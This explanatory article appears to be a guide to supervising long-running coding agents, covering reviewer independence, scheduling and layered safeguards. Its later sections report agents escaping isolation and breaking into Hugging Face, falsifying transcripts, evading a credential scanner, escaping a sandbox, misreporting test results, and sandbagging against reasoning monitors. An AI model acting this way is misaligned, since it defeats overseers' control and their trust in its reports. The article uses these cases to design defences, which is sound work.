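Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Letting it reason for longer didn't reliably help. The tasks were short and the models are now about a year old, so the size of the effect may differ on a long run. An easy remedy is for the harness to start the reviewer in a new conversation, even if it uses the same model. The self-review that Hu and colleagues tested kept the old conversation, which may be one reason it worked less well than a separate reviewer. The audit in Codex Goals also keeps the old conversation.

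Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. They measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The errors of ten small open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so their votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy only from their average of 92% to 93.3%. On a second set of questions,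 about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average of 71%.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same basic design, or were more accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (0.07), but a weak reviewer can be independent mainly because it makes mistakes of its own. A mixed panel of 11 models was more independent than the three leading models from different companies, but slightly less accurate on the first set of questions.

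Other kinds of task show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with decision models, another type of judge. It lists unwritten conventions among the possible causes but could not determine which was responsible.

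Little of this evidence comes from agents reviewing code, so the owner can't assume that her agents' errors correlate to the same degree. But it does suggest that three leading models reading the same ambiguous sentence in the task may well misread it in the same way. She gains more independence by giving the reviewer something the worker didn't rely on, such as the payment provider's list of response codes or a live test account.

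### Do models prefer their own work?

Judges can also be biased towards text from their own model. This bias, called self-preference, is a separate problem from shared errors. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four model judges scored agents' conversations with dissatisfied customers. All four favoured agents from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias on programming tasks too, even when judges worked from a list of criteria.

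Some of the earlier evidence that models favor their own answers is weaker than it looks, because several measurements didn't separate this bias from real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answers to a weak model's.

In code review, a judge's bias towards its own model seems to matter mostly in close comparisons. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of coding runs, with one run from each model in every pair. Both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work on average, but they differed in how strongly they preferred it and in their verdicts on borderline cases. Half of the bias came from the most subjective measure, how pleasant the agent was to work with, where 11 verdicts shifted towards the judge's own model and none shifted the other way. The payment owner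 can avoid most of this bias by asking the reviewer whether an order ships after a declined card, instead of asking for a score out of ten.

### Setting up a reviewer for the payment service

The reviewer needs the owner's task, the library's manual, the old code and the change. It shouldn't start with the worker's summary, because a reviewer that reads "the library returns a code for declined cards" may stop looking for the error. It shouldn't see the test result either, because of how it affected the reviewers at Meta and Duke. The harness can also remove the worker's comments for this first reading, since persuasive comments helped shortcuts spread. Nobody has tested these restrictions together, and some withhold information. A comment may explain a choice that otherwise looks wrong, so the reviewer can read the comments before it finally rejects the change.

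A reviewer that sees only the finished code can't tell whether the worker edited a test and then restored it. Checking for this requires the transcript, but the transcript also contains the worker's arguments, so the owner can give the check to a separate reviewer that sees only the commands and their output.

The reviewer should be able to run the service. Reading the code wasn't enough to pick out the failing programs in *AgentSWE*, and Anthropic's evaluator found the silent record button by using the program. But the reviewer should work in a disposable copy with a test account, and it shouldn't repair anything. Once it edits the code, it becomes a second worker, and the repair needs a reviewer of its own. Its instructions could look like this:

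```
INPUT: The task, the library's manual, the old code and the change.

The reviewing agent should check what happens at each call site when the bank declines the card, whether an order can ship unpaid, whether a customer can pay twice, and whether an engineer new to the service could follow the code.

The reviewer marks each call site ACCEPT, REJECT or UNSURE and cites the line that decided the verdict. To reject a call site for a wrong result, the reviewer must supply a test payment that shows it.

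LIMITS: Work only in this copy and use only the test account.
Do not change the service.
```

The reviewer should look at the first batch of ten call sites before the worker goes on. Later passes will use that code as a pattern, and a fault takes less work to fix at ten call sites than at 200. After that, a review every 50 call sites and one at the end may be enough. On the first few reviews, the owner should read the log, as Anthropic's engineer did, for faults that the reviewer noticed and then excused.

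She also has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer and `check.sh` disagree. If the check fails and the reviewer approves, the work goes back, because approval doesn't fix the failed payment. If the reviewer says the test itself is wrong, as one was in the Bun port, the harness should save that claim for the owner. Otherwise, a worker could game the check by convincing the reviewer to waive a test.

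If the check passes but the reviewer rejects the work, the harness runs a test payment supplied by the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer claims that call site 131 releases an order after a card is declined. If the order ships, the fault is real, so the harness returns the call site to the worker and adds the test payment to the check so that no later pass can reintroduce the fault. If the order doesn't ship, no evidence supports the rejection, and the work can continue with a note left for someone to read in the morning.

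A reviewer can't back up a complaint about readability with a failing test, so the harness can send each one back to the worker once and, if the reviewer still objects, leave it for the owner to decide. Without this limit, a worker and a reviewer with different tastes could spend the night disagreeing over variable names.

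## Supervising many agents on a schedule

The review agent for the payment service starts only when a worker hands over a batch. If a worker hangs at midnight, no batch arrives and nothing checks why. Suppose the owner also splits the 200 call sites among four workers to finish sooner. She now needs a supervising agent that a timer or an event can wake to check on all four.

### What wakes the supervisor

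The simplest timer is Claude Code's `/loop` command. If the owner sets no interval, the agent picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check, and waits longer when nothing is pending. A fixed interval is safer for supervision, because the agent can mistake hung workers for idle ones and wait longer before checking again.

Anthropic documents several limits on scheduled prompts. They run only between turns, so an inspection scheduled in a worker's own session would have to wait for the worker to finish its turn, and would never run if the worker hung. The supervisor therefore needs its own session. If several inspections come due while the supervisor is busy, only one runs. A half-hourly inspection can start up to 15 minutes late, but the delay is the same each time, so inspections stay 30 minutes apart. The timer expires after seven days, or stops sooner if the session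 closes.

Tasks scheduled in the desktop app run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Cloud tasks run even with the laptop closed, but at most once an hour. They can also start on an event, such as an alert from a monitoring program or a new pull request (a proposed change that someone must approve before it joins the main code). Events alert the supervisor sooner than a timer does, but a hung worker produces no events, so the owner still needs the timer.

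The `/goal` command's reminders to check background work come at increasing intervals. If a goal starts waiting on a test run at 22:00, reminders are due at 22:30, 23:30 and 1:30, and then every two hours. The longer gaps save tokens on slow jobs, but if a job looks healthy at 23:30 and hangs at 23:40, the next reminder to check it isn't due until 1:30. According to Anthropic, an idle interactive session gets at most three reminders before they pause until a person types something, so the one at 1:30 could be the last. A session started from a script gets a reminder only when a turn ends, and one that is only waiting may get none.

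### Separate copies, shared queues and different roles

Four workers editing one folder would overwrite each other's changes and test each other's half-finished code, so each needs its own copy of the folder. They also need a shared queue so that no two take the same call site. Symphony, a specification that OpenAI released in 2026, uses a team's task board as the queue. OpenAI says Symphony gives each open task its own workspace, keeps an agent running there until the task is done, and restarts agents that crash or stall.

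Queues that agents manage themselves can fail. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once to build a web browser at the start of 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first version of the system in which all agents had the same role and claimed tasks in a shared file that they had to lock before editing. Some forgot to release the lock, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Because no agent was responsible for the whole browser, the agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

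Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, each worker did one task, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This system wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor says it used trillions of tokens but doesn't say how much they cost.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that Cursor removed the judge and gave one lead agent nine duties, including planning, checking on workers, merging their changes and deciding when the work was finished. The lead agent began to sleep at random, stop other agents and claim too early that the work was finished. Lin blames the number of duties, though removing the judge had also removed the only independent check on whether the work was finished. In the final design, planners write no code, and each worker sends its planner a written handoff with its results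 and concerns.

At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one small error could halt work as many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor then tolerated a small, steady number of errors, and it recommends a repair pass on a snapshot before release. That was reasonable for a research browser not meant for outside use. The payment owner could work the same way only if the merged code had to pass all of `check.sh` at the end. In another Cursor experiment, a three-week migration of the company's own editor code passed its automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

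*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 agents without a supervising agent. Each agent ran in an endless loop with its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison relays an outside review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation.

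The arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test, but the kernel was one huge task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had the established compiler GCC build most of the kernel and gave the new compiler only a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault was in those files. This let each agent work on a different set.

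Carlini also found that agents would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones until he enforced tests on every change. The compiler still relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. He put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received, because agents given a faulty check will solve the wrong problem.

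### Choosing the interval

If a supervisor looks every *T* hours, a fault that starts at a random moment runs for *T*/2 hours on average before the next look. Suppose faults start λ times an hour, each costs *C* for every hour it runs, and an inspection costs *K*. Inspections and undetected faults together then cost, per hour of the run:

*K*/*T* + λ*CT*/2

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

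*T* = √(2*K* / (λ*C*))

Tokens are probably the smaller part of *C*. If Carlini's 16 agents ran around the clock, they cost about $60 an hour, or just under $4 each. The payment owner would also have to find and undo the bad edits in the morning, so suppose an hour of faulty work costs her $40. Suppose also that about once every ten hours one of her four workers goes wrong (λ = 0.1), and that inspecting all four costs $1.

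| Interval | Average time a fault runs | Inspections, per hour | Faults, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | $12.00 | $0.17 | $12.17 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 42 minutes | 21 minutes | $1.43 | $1.40 | $2.83 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | $0.25 | $8.00 | $8.25 |

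Any interval between half an hour and an hour works about equally well, so rough guesses are good enough. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of *C*, so an estimate of *C* that is four times too high only halves the interval.

The formula assumes that every inspection finds every fault. If each inspection independently has a probability *d* of detecting a fault, the average time a fault runs rises to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). With half-hourly inspections that each detect a fault half the time, a fault runs for 45 minutes on average instead of 15. Inspecting more often won't help if the supervisor can't recognise the fault at all.

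An inspection can also wrongly interrupt a healthy worker. If one in twenty does, and each interruption loses $20 of work, the average cost of an inspection rises from $1 to $2, and the best interval grows from 42 minutes to an hour.

A fault in the first hour can do more damage than the same fault late in the run, because later agents copy patterns from earlier code, including shortcuts. The owner could therefore have the supervisor check every 15 minutes at first and every 45 minutes later.

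A plain script can reduce the computing time each scheduled check takes by deciding whether to run the model. GitHub (2026) describes a scheduled agent that inspects the structure of a code base and skips the analysis when nothing has changed, which could save hours of computing time over a month. The payment owner has to be careful with such a rule, because a worker that has changed nothing for an hour may have hung.

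### Alive, busy and right

A worker's process may be running without producing anything, or the worker may be producing a lot of wrong code. The owner should have the supervisor test for these two problems separately.

| Signal | Evidence in the payment service | What the supervisor does without it |
|---|---|---|
| The process is alive | The worker's own process is running | Restarts it from the last saved change |
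| It is producing output | New edits or test results since the last look | Reads the recent output, then stops the stuck command or restarts the worker |
| The output is right | Fewer old calls, and passing tests for the changed files | Redirects the worker, or stops it and keeps its copy for the owner |

Running the full test suite on the four copies in turn would take 40 minutes, so the supervisor uses quicker tests and the harness runs `check.sh` on the merged code.

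In *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (2026), Alkis Yuvanelis describes an overnight job that got both of the first two signals wrong. The job starts coding agents on his projects, sends their commits to a shared server and writes a report. One report described a quiet night with no tasks ready, then listed twelve pieces of finished work that the job had failed to send. None of that work existed. The launcher could not find the agent program, which had moved the day before.

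The job checked once a minute whether each agent's process existed. When an agent died immediately, the first check still found its launcher running and the next check came 60 seconds later, so the job recorded a one-minute run. Twelve of these waits took up 720 of the job's 726 seconds.

The job checked whether an agent had produced anything by comparing the latest commit on the agent's branch with the server's copy of that branch. A new branch had no copy on the server, so the lookup failed and the script used the word "none" instead. No commit identifier equals "none", so the script always concluded that there was work to send. It had given the same message for twelve real runs two nights earlier, and Yuvanelis hadn't noticed the problem.

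Nothing marked a task as attempted either, so the job kept starting agents for the same two projects until it reached its cap of twelve sessions. A supervisor for the payment service should also limit restarts.

The repaired script compares the branch's latest commit before and after the agent runs. If the commit is the same and the run took less than 30 seconds, the script reports a failed start. When Yuvanelis tried it with a command that succeeds immediately, it wrongly reported a failed start. In another trial it correctly detected a new commit, but that commit changed no files. The script can therefore detect that an agent made a commit, but not whether the agent did any work or whether the work was right.

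He recommends testing a status report on a night when its contents should differ. The payment owner can do this in the afternoon with three short trials: one where the worker can't start, one where it starts but does nothing, and one where it makes a bad edit. The supervisor should report each differently.

A healthy worker can also look stuck. According to All Things How, Symphony by default retries an agent after five minutes of inactivity. The payment service's test suite takes ten minutes, so if it prints nothing until the end, a supervisor with that setting could restart a healthy worker every time the worker runs the suite. The owner can raise the limit or have the suite print a line as each group of tests finishes.

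Some products report a status that is easy to mistake for the third signal. A cloud task in Claude Code can show "Succeeded", but according to Anthropic this describes only how the session ended. If a blocked network connection kept the agent from doing the work, the owner has to read the transcript to find out.

### Work that never starts

A supervisor that never starts can't report anything. Idapixl's *The Alarm Clock Was Broken* describes a script that was meant to start an agent session every few hours but failed for six days before anyone noticed. The launch command contained an option that didn't exist, and the program around it hid the error message. A file that counted the day's sessions stayed at zero throughout, but the script used that count only to prevent too many sessions, so a zero let it proceed.

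In another case, a safeguard against running two copies of an automation at once caused the failure. In *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule*, a user named varunt reported that an automation had not run since 20 March. Cursor's support staff found that the timer was working, but an earlier run had got stuck and the system still listed it as active, so it skipped every later run. The user discovered the problem, and nobody in the exchange mentioned an alarm.

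An alarm is little use if it fails together with the agent. In Bartak (2026), *The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm*, both failed because the budget for GitHub Actions, a service that runs scheduled jobs, ran out on 31 August. The payment owner should put her alarm on a different machine and account, and have it go off when a scheduled message does not arrive. If the workers start at 22:00, for example, the message could be due by 22:45 and give the number of old calls left. A message that said only "still running" would not be enough, since Yuvanelis's job sent its report on time.

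The deadline needs some slack. According to GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026), new jobs for the Copilot cloud agent could not start for about 50 minutes on 5 August 2026. The last of the backlog cleared about an hour later, and no jobs were lost. An owner who restarted a delayed job after ten minutes might have ended up with two workers on the same call sites.

### Five months with eight repositories

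Dan Holloran, a software developer, has run a small version of this since the summer of 2026, which he describes in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*. A Mac mini starts a supervising agent five times a day to work on eight of his code repositories. The runs are four or five hours apart, so when a problem arises at a random time, the next run is nearly two and a half hours away on average.

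The supervisor, which runs on Anthropic's Opus model, builds a queue in a fixed order:

1. Main code that is failing its automated tests
2. Pull requests with failing tests
3. Pull requests on which Holloran has left comments
4. Open requests for fixes and features, by priority
5. Ideas for improvements from earlier work

It gives each task to a worker on the smaller Sonnet model, with a short brief and a fresh copy of the code. The worker runs the repository's checks, then sends its changes to a separate Opus process for review, which sees the changes but none of the worker's reasoning. The worker fixes what the reviewer finds and resubmits until the reviewer replies "No issues found".

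Holloran merges every pull request himself. The workers use a separate account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. The system requests his review only after every automated test has passed, and it records the decisions he needs to make as numbered questions in a file. Each pull request lists the checks that ran, the number of review rounds and any findings the worker skipped, which he reads first.

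In one busy run in November, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took three hours, he averaged five minutes on each. He doesn't report how many of the merged changes later proved faulty or how a typical run compares, so we can't tell from these figures how often the agents' work was correct or how often he usually accepts it.

His list of problems is more informative. Workers reported that tests had passed when they had failed on the shared test system. Jobs exited with a success code after failing. Once the repositories were private, testing used up a month's allowance of time in 11 days. The supervisor writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, and some of its 98 notes correct earlier ones. Two rules it had learned for telling random test failures from real ones turned out to be false. A supervisor that reads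 its own notes can therefore repeat a mistake on every run until a test result or a person contradicts the note.

### Who checks the supervisor

The supervisor can also hang, and it can't detect this itself. Gas Town, a harness that the programmer Steve Yegge built to run many agents, handles this with layers of checks. Its *Dog Infrastructure* document describes a long-running agent called the Deacon, which patrols the other agents and writes the time to a file at the start of each round. Every three minutes, an ordinary program starts a second agent, Boot, which checks that file and the Deacon's screen, decides whether to wake the Deacon, and exits. Boot starts afresh each time, so confusion from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. If Boot fails, the ordinary program checks the file directly, and if nothing can restore the system, a person gets a message.

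An agent sits in the middle because the ordinary program can't tell a stuck agent from one that is thinking. But Gas Town uses plain code to shut down an unresponsive agent. The code sends up to three messages asking for the word "ALIVE", waits one, two and then four minutes for a reply, and ends the session if none comes. This check is predictable and uses no tokens, but it only tests whether the agent responds, so a worker that has misread the library's manual would still pass.

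The program checks only whether the Deacon's session exists, so it can miss that the agent has stopped if the session is still open. According to the documentation, users should clear such dead sessions before restarting.

Gas Town also depended on its underlying model. Willison (2026) quotes Yegge as saying that it worked brilliantly up to Claude Opus 4.6 but broke down with Opus 4.7, which always tried to adjust Gas Town before doing any real work. Yegge's is the only account, and he mentions other problems too. But if every layer of supervision uses the same model, one update can change the workers and all their supervisors at once.

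Adding another agent at the top would leave the owner with the same question about that agent. If it read only the supervisor's summary, it would have no evidence that the supervisor lacked, and it might well share the supervisor's errors. The chain has to end in checks that fail for different reasons than the agents do. The payment owner can rely on the alarm on her other machine to find out whether anything is running. She needs the result of `check.sh` on a clean copy to find out whether the code works, much as Carlini relied on GCC and not on an agent's opinion of the kernel. These checks can also be wrong, but a change of model doesn't affect them, and no worker can change their results by arguing. If their results contradict the supervisor's report, the harness should stop merging and message her.

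## What people must still oversee

When `check.sh` passes on a clean copy, the owner has good evidence that the migrated service works, but no evidence of how the worker did the migration. Suppose the worker couldn't tell how the new library reports a declined card, so it took a live payment key from an old configuration file and charged a real customer to find out. The resulting code could still be correct and pass the check, and nothing in it would show the charge.

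### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though nobody had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but some found weaknesses in a shared service for installing software and used it to reach one another and the internet.

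The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their own task was impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

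Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face for the answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to read their transcripts too, and to reject flags obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the scorer never looked at how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. The scorer also wouldn't have marked them down for breaking into another company.

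People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The shared service failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but its incident-response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or what it meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

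This may not fully apply to ordinary work, because the agents were given hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with the usual protections off. OpenAI later found that its standard harness and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so.

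### When every step looks acceptable

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes milder cases from the company's everyday work, involving an internal model built to work for very long periods. A user told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent this, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so it disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it.

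A control that approves or blocks one action at a time has trouble with behaviour like this, because each step may be harmless even though the whole sequence is harmful. OpenAI stopped internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. It then replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it did anything, but it could have been serious on a machine serving customers.

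OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks that followed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the same thing on a smaller scale. Several software practitioners said that agents had done more than they were asked while staying inside the folders opened to them. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to that particular command, but not if the user objected to its purpose. The payment owner should therefore prohibit outcomes, as in "never charge a real card", because a rule against one method, such as "do not use the key in `old.conf`", leaves other routes open.

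### What to settle before the run

Written prohibitions work only if the worker follows them, so for anything that could do lasting harm, the owner also needs a limit the worker can't remove.

| What to settle | For the payment service | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the code and a test account, with no live keys or customer data | The worker's machine doesn't contain them |
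| Network | The payment provider's test system and nothing else | A firewall outside the worker's machine |
| Spending | A ceiling on tokens and on test charges | Settings in accounts the worker can't open |
| Actions that need a person | Merging, releasing, changing live data | A separate account that holds these rights |
| Stopping | End the worker's machine and cancel its keys | A script on another machine |
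| Responsibility | The owner, and a colleague if she can't be reached | A written rule for each kind of alert |

To decide whether a limit belongs in this table or in the prompt, she can ask what would happen if the worker ignored it. Ignoring her preferred order for the call sites wastes some time, but ignoring a rule about live keys can take customers' money. She should also ask whether the worker could change the limit with the permissions it has, because a limit it can change, such as a spending counter in a file in its own folder, is only a reminder.

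If one limit fails, the others should also keep working. OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and contain intrusions. In July, the service for installing software had its own internet connection, and many runs used the same credential for it, so a weakness in that one service undermined much of the isolation. If the payment owner overlooks a live key in an old file, the firewall still keeps the worker from using it, and if she sets up the firewall incorrectly, the worker still has no key.

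Stopping an agent takes more than ending its process. In the first hours of their response, OpenAI's staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The payment owner's script should cancel the worker's keys, remove any jobs the worker has scheduled and keep its disk for inspection. She should test the script in the afternoon, on a worker that is in the middle of a task.

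The 27 June alert reached people who could have acted, so the people responsible for a run also need a rule for what to do when nobody is sure. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A sleeping owner can't investigate in that time, so her harness should pause the run at once and let her decide whether to restart it. If the alarm is false, she loses a few hours of migration time, which is an acceptable delay.

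### Watching what the worker does

The owner needs a record of the overnight run, and the worker's own transcript may not be enough. METR found that agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In places, the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR saw were small. The agents falsified the transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, and a worker that expects a review might have a similar reason to falsify its own.

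A second record should come from systems the worker can't edit. The firewall can log every attempted connection, the payment provider keeps a list of test charges, and the code server records each change it receives. If the transcript shows 12 test charges and the provider lists 40, the owner has a discrepancy to investigate.

Alerts can use the same records. For the payment service, a short list is enough: attempts to connect anywhere except the test system or to open files outside the working copy, changes to the tests, new scheduled jobs, and mass deletions. Some alerts should depend on totals. In the simulated attacks of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a forbidden payment into small ones always worked when there was no limit on the total and never worked when there was one.

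A model can judge actions that fixed rules don't cover. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, which the classifier blocked. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. It missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, so an overnight run waits until morning.

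Many developers also monitor the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. In July, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

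On 3 September, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade detection.

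In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging, but if the monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning, some of it could come from what the model no longer writes down. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. For the payment owner, alarming reasoning is a good reason to pause the run, but the log of actions is worth checking even when the reasoning looks clean.

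### How much people can review

All these records and alerts end with a person, and people can't read faster because agents write faster. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. (AI use itself probably accounts for less than that. The main estimate, which compares each developer with their own past and allows for company-wide trends, is about 1.5 times.)

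Pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to get through. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved roughly twice as many changes as before without commenting. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

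The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't need unusually many bug fixes afterward. Perhaps much of the lost review had not been catching problems. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that is hard to maintain, and the study covers only one company, which was keen on AI.

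Public projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, but a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' open-source projects, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but below 30% of those by "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. Only about half of that group's changes had a review in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the gap predates the agents.

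Reviewers' behavior also changes as they see more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate for these rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, their approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The paper suggests that reviewers had got used to approving. They may also have learned, correctly, that most of this work was fine, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using approval rates.

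Planting a dangerous command avoids that problem, because the right answer is known. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

Those figures are the main argument for asking people less often. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they check them more carefully for danger, since some rejections must be matters of taste. A prompt about a single command often gives them little to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the user had faced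 a prompt that showed a command but not its effect, such as a request to run a set-up script that could contain anything. In 80, the user had turned approvals off.

Anthropic's experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much a person adds to an automatic check. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it would have allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the prompts would have added about half a percentage point.

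That result isn't conclusive. Anthropic was testing its own product and didn't report in its post how often auto mode blocks safe commands. The testers were working on unfamiliar projects with nothing of their own at stake, so the payment owner might well be quicker than they were to notice a command that touches live payments. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

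Asking less often also leaves more actions nobody looks at. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a policy that asked only about payment amounts and new payees. Under this policy, 31% of attacks succeeded, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. The simulation used an assumed rate for how quickly people tire, so the exact figures matter less than its conclusion that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the important actions.

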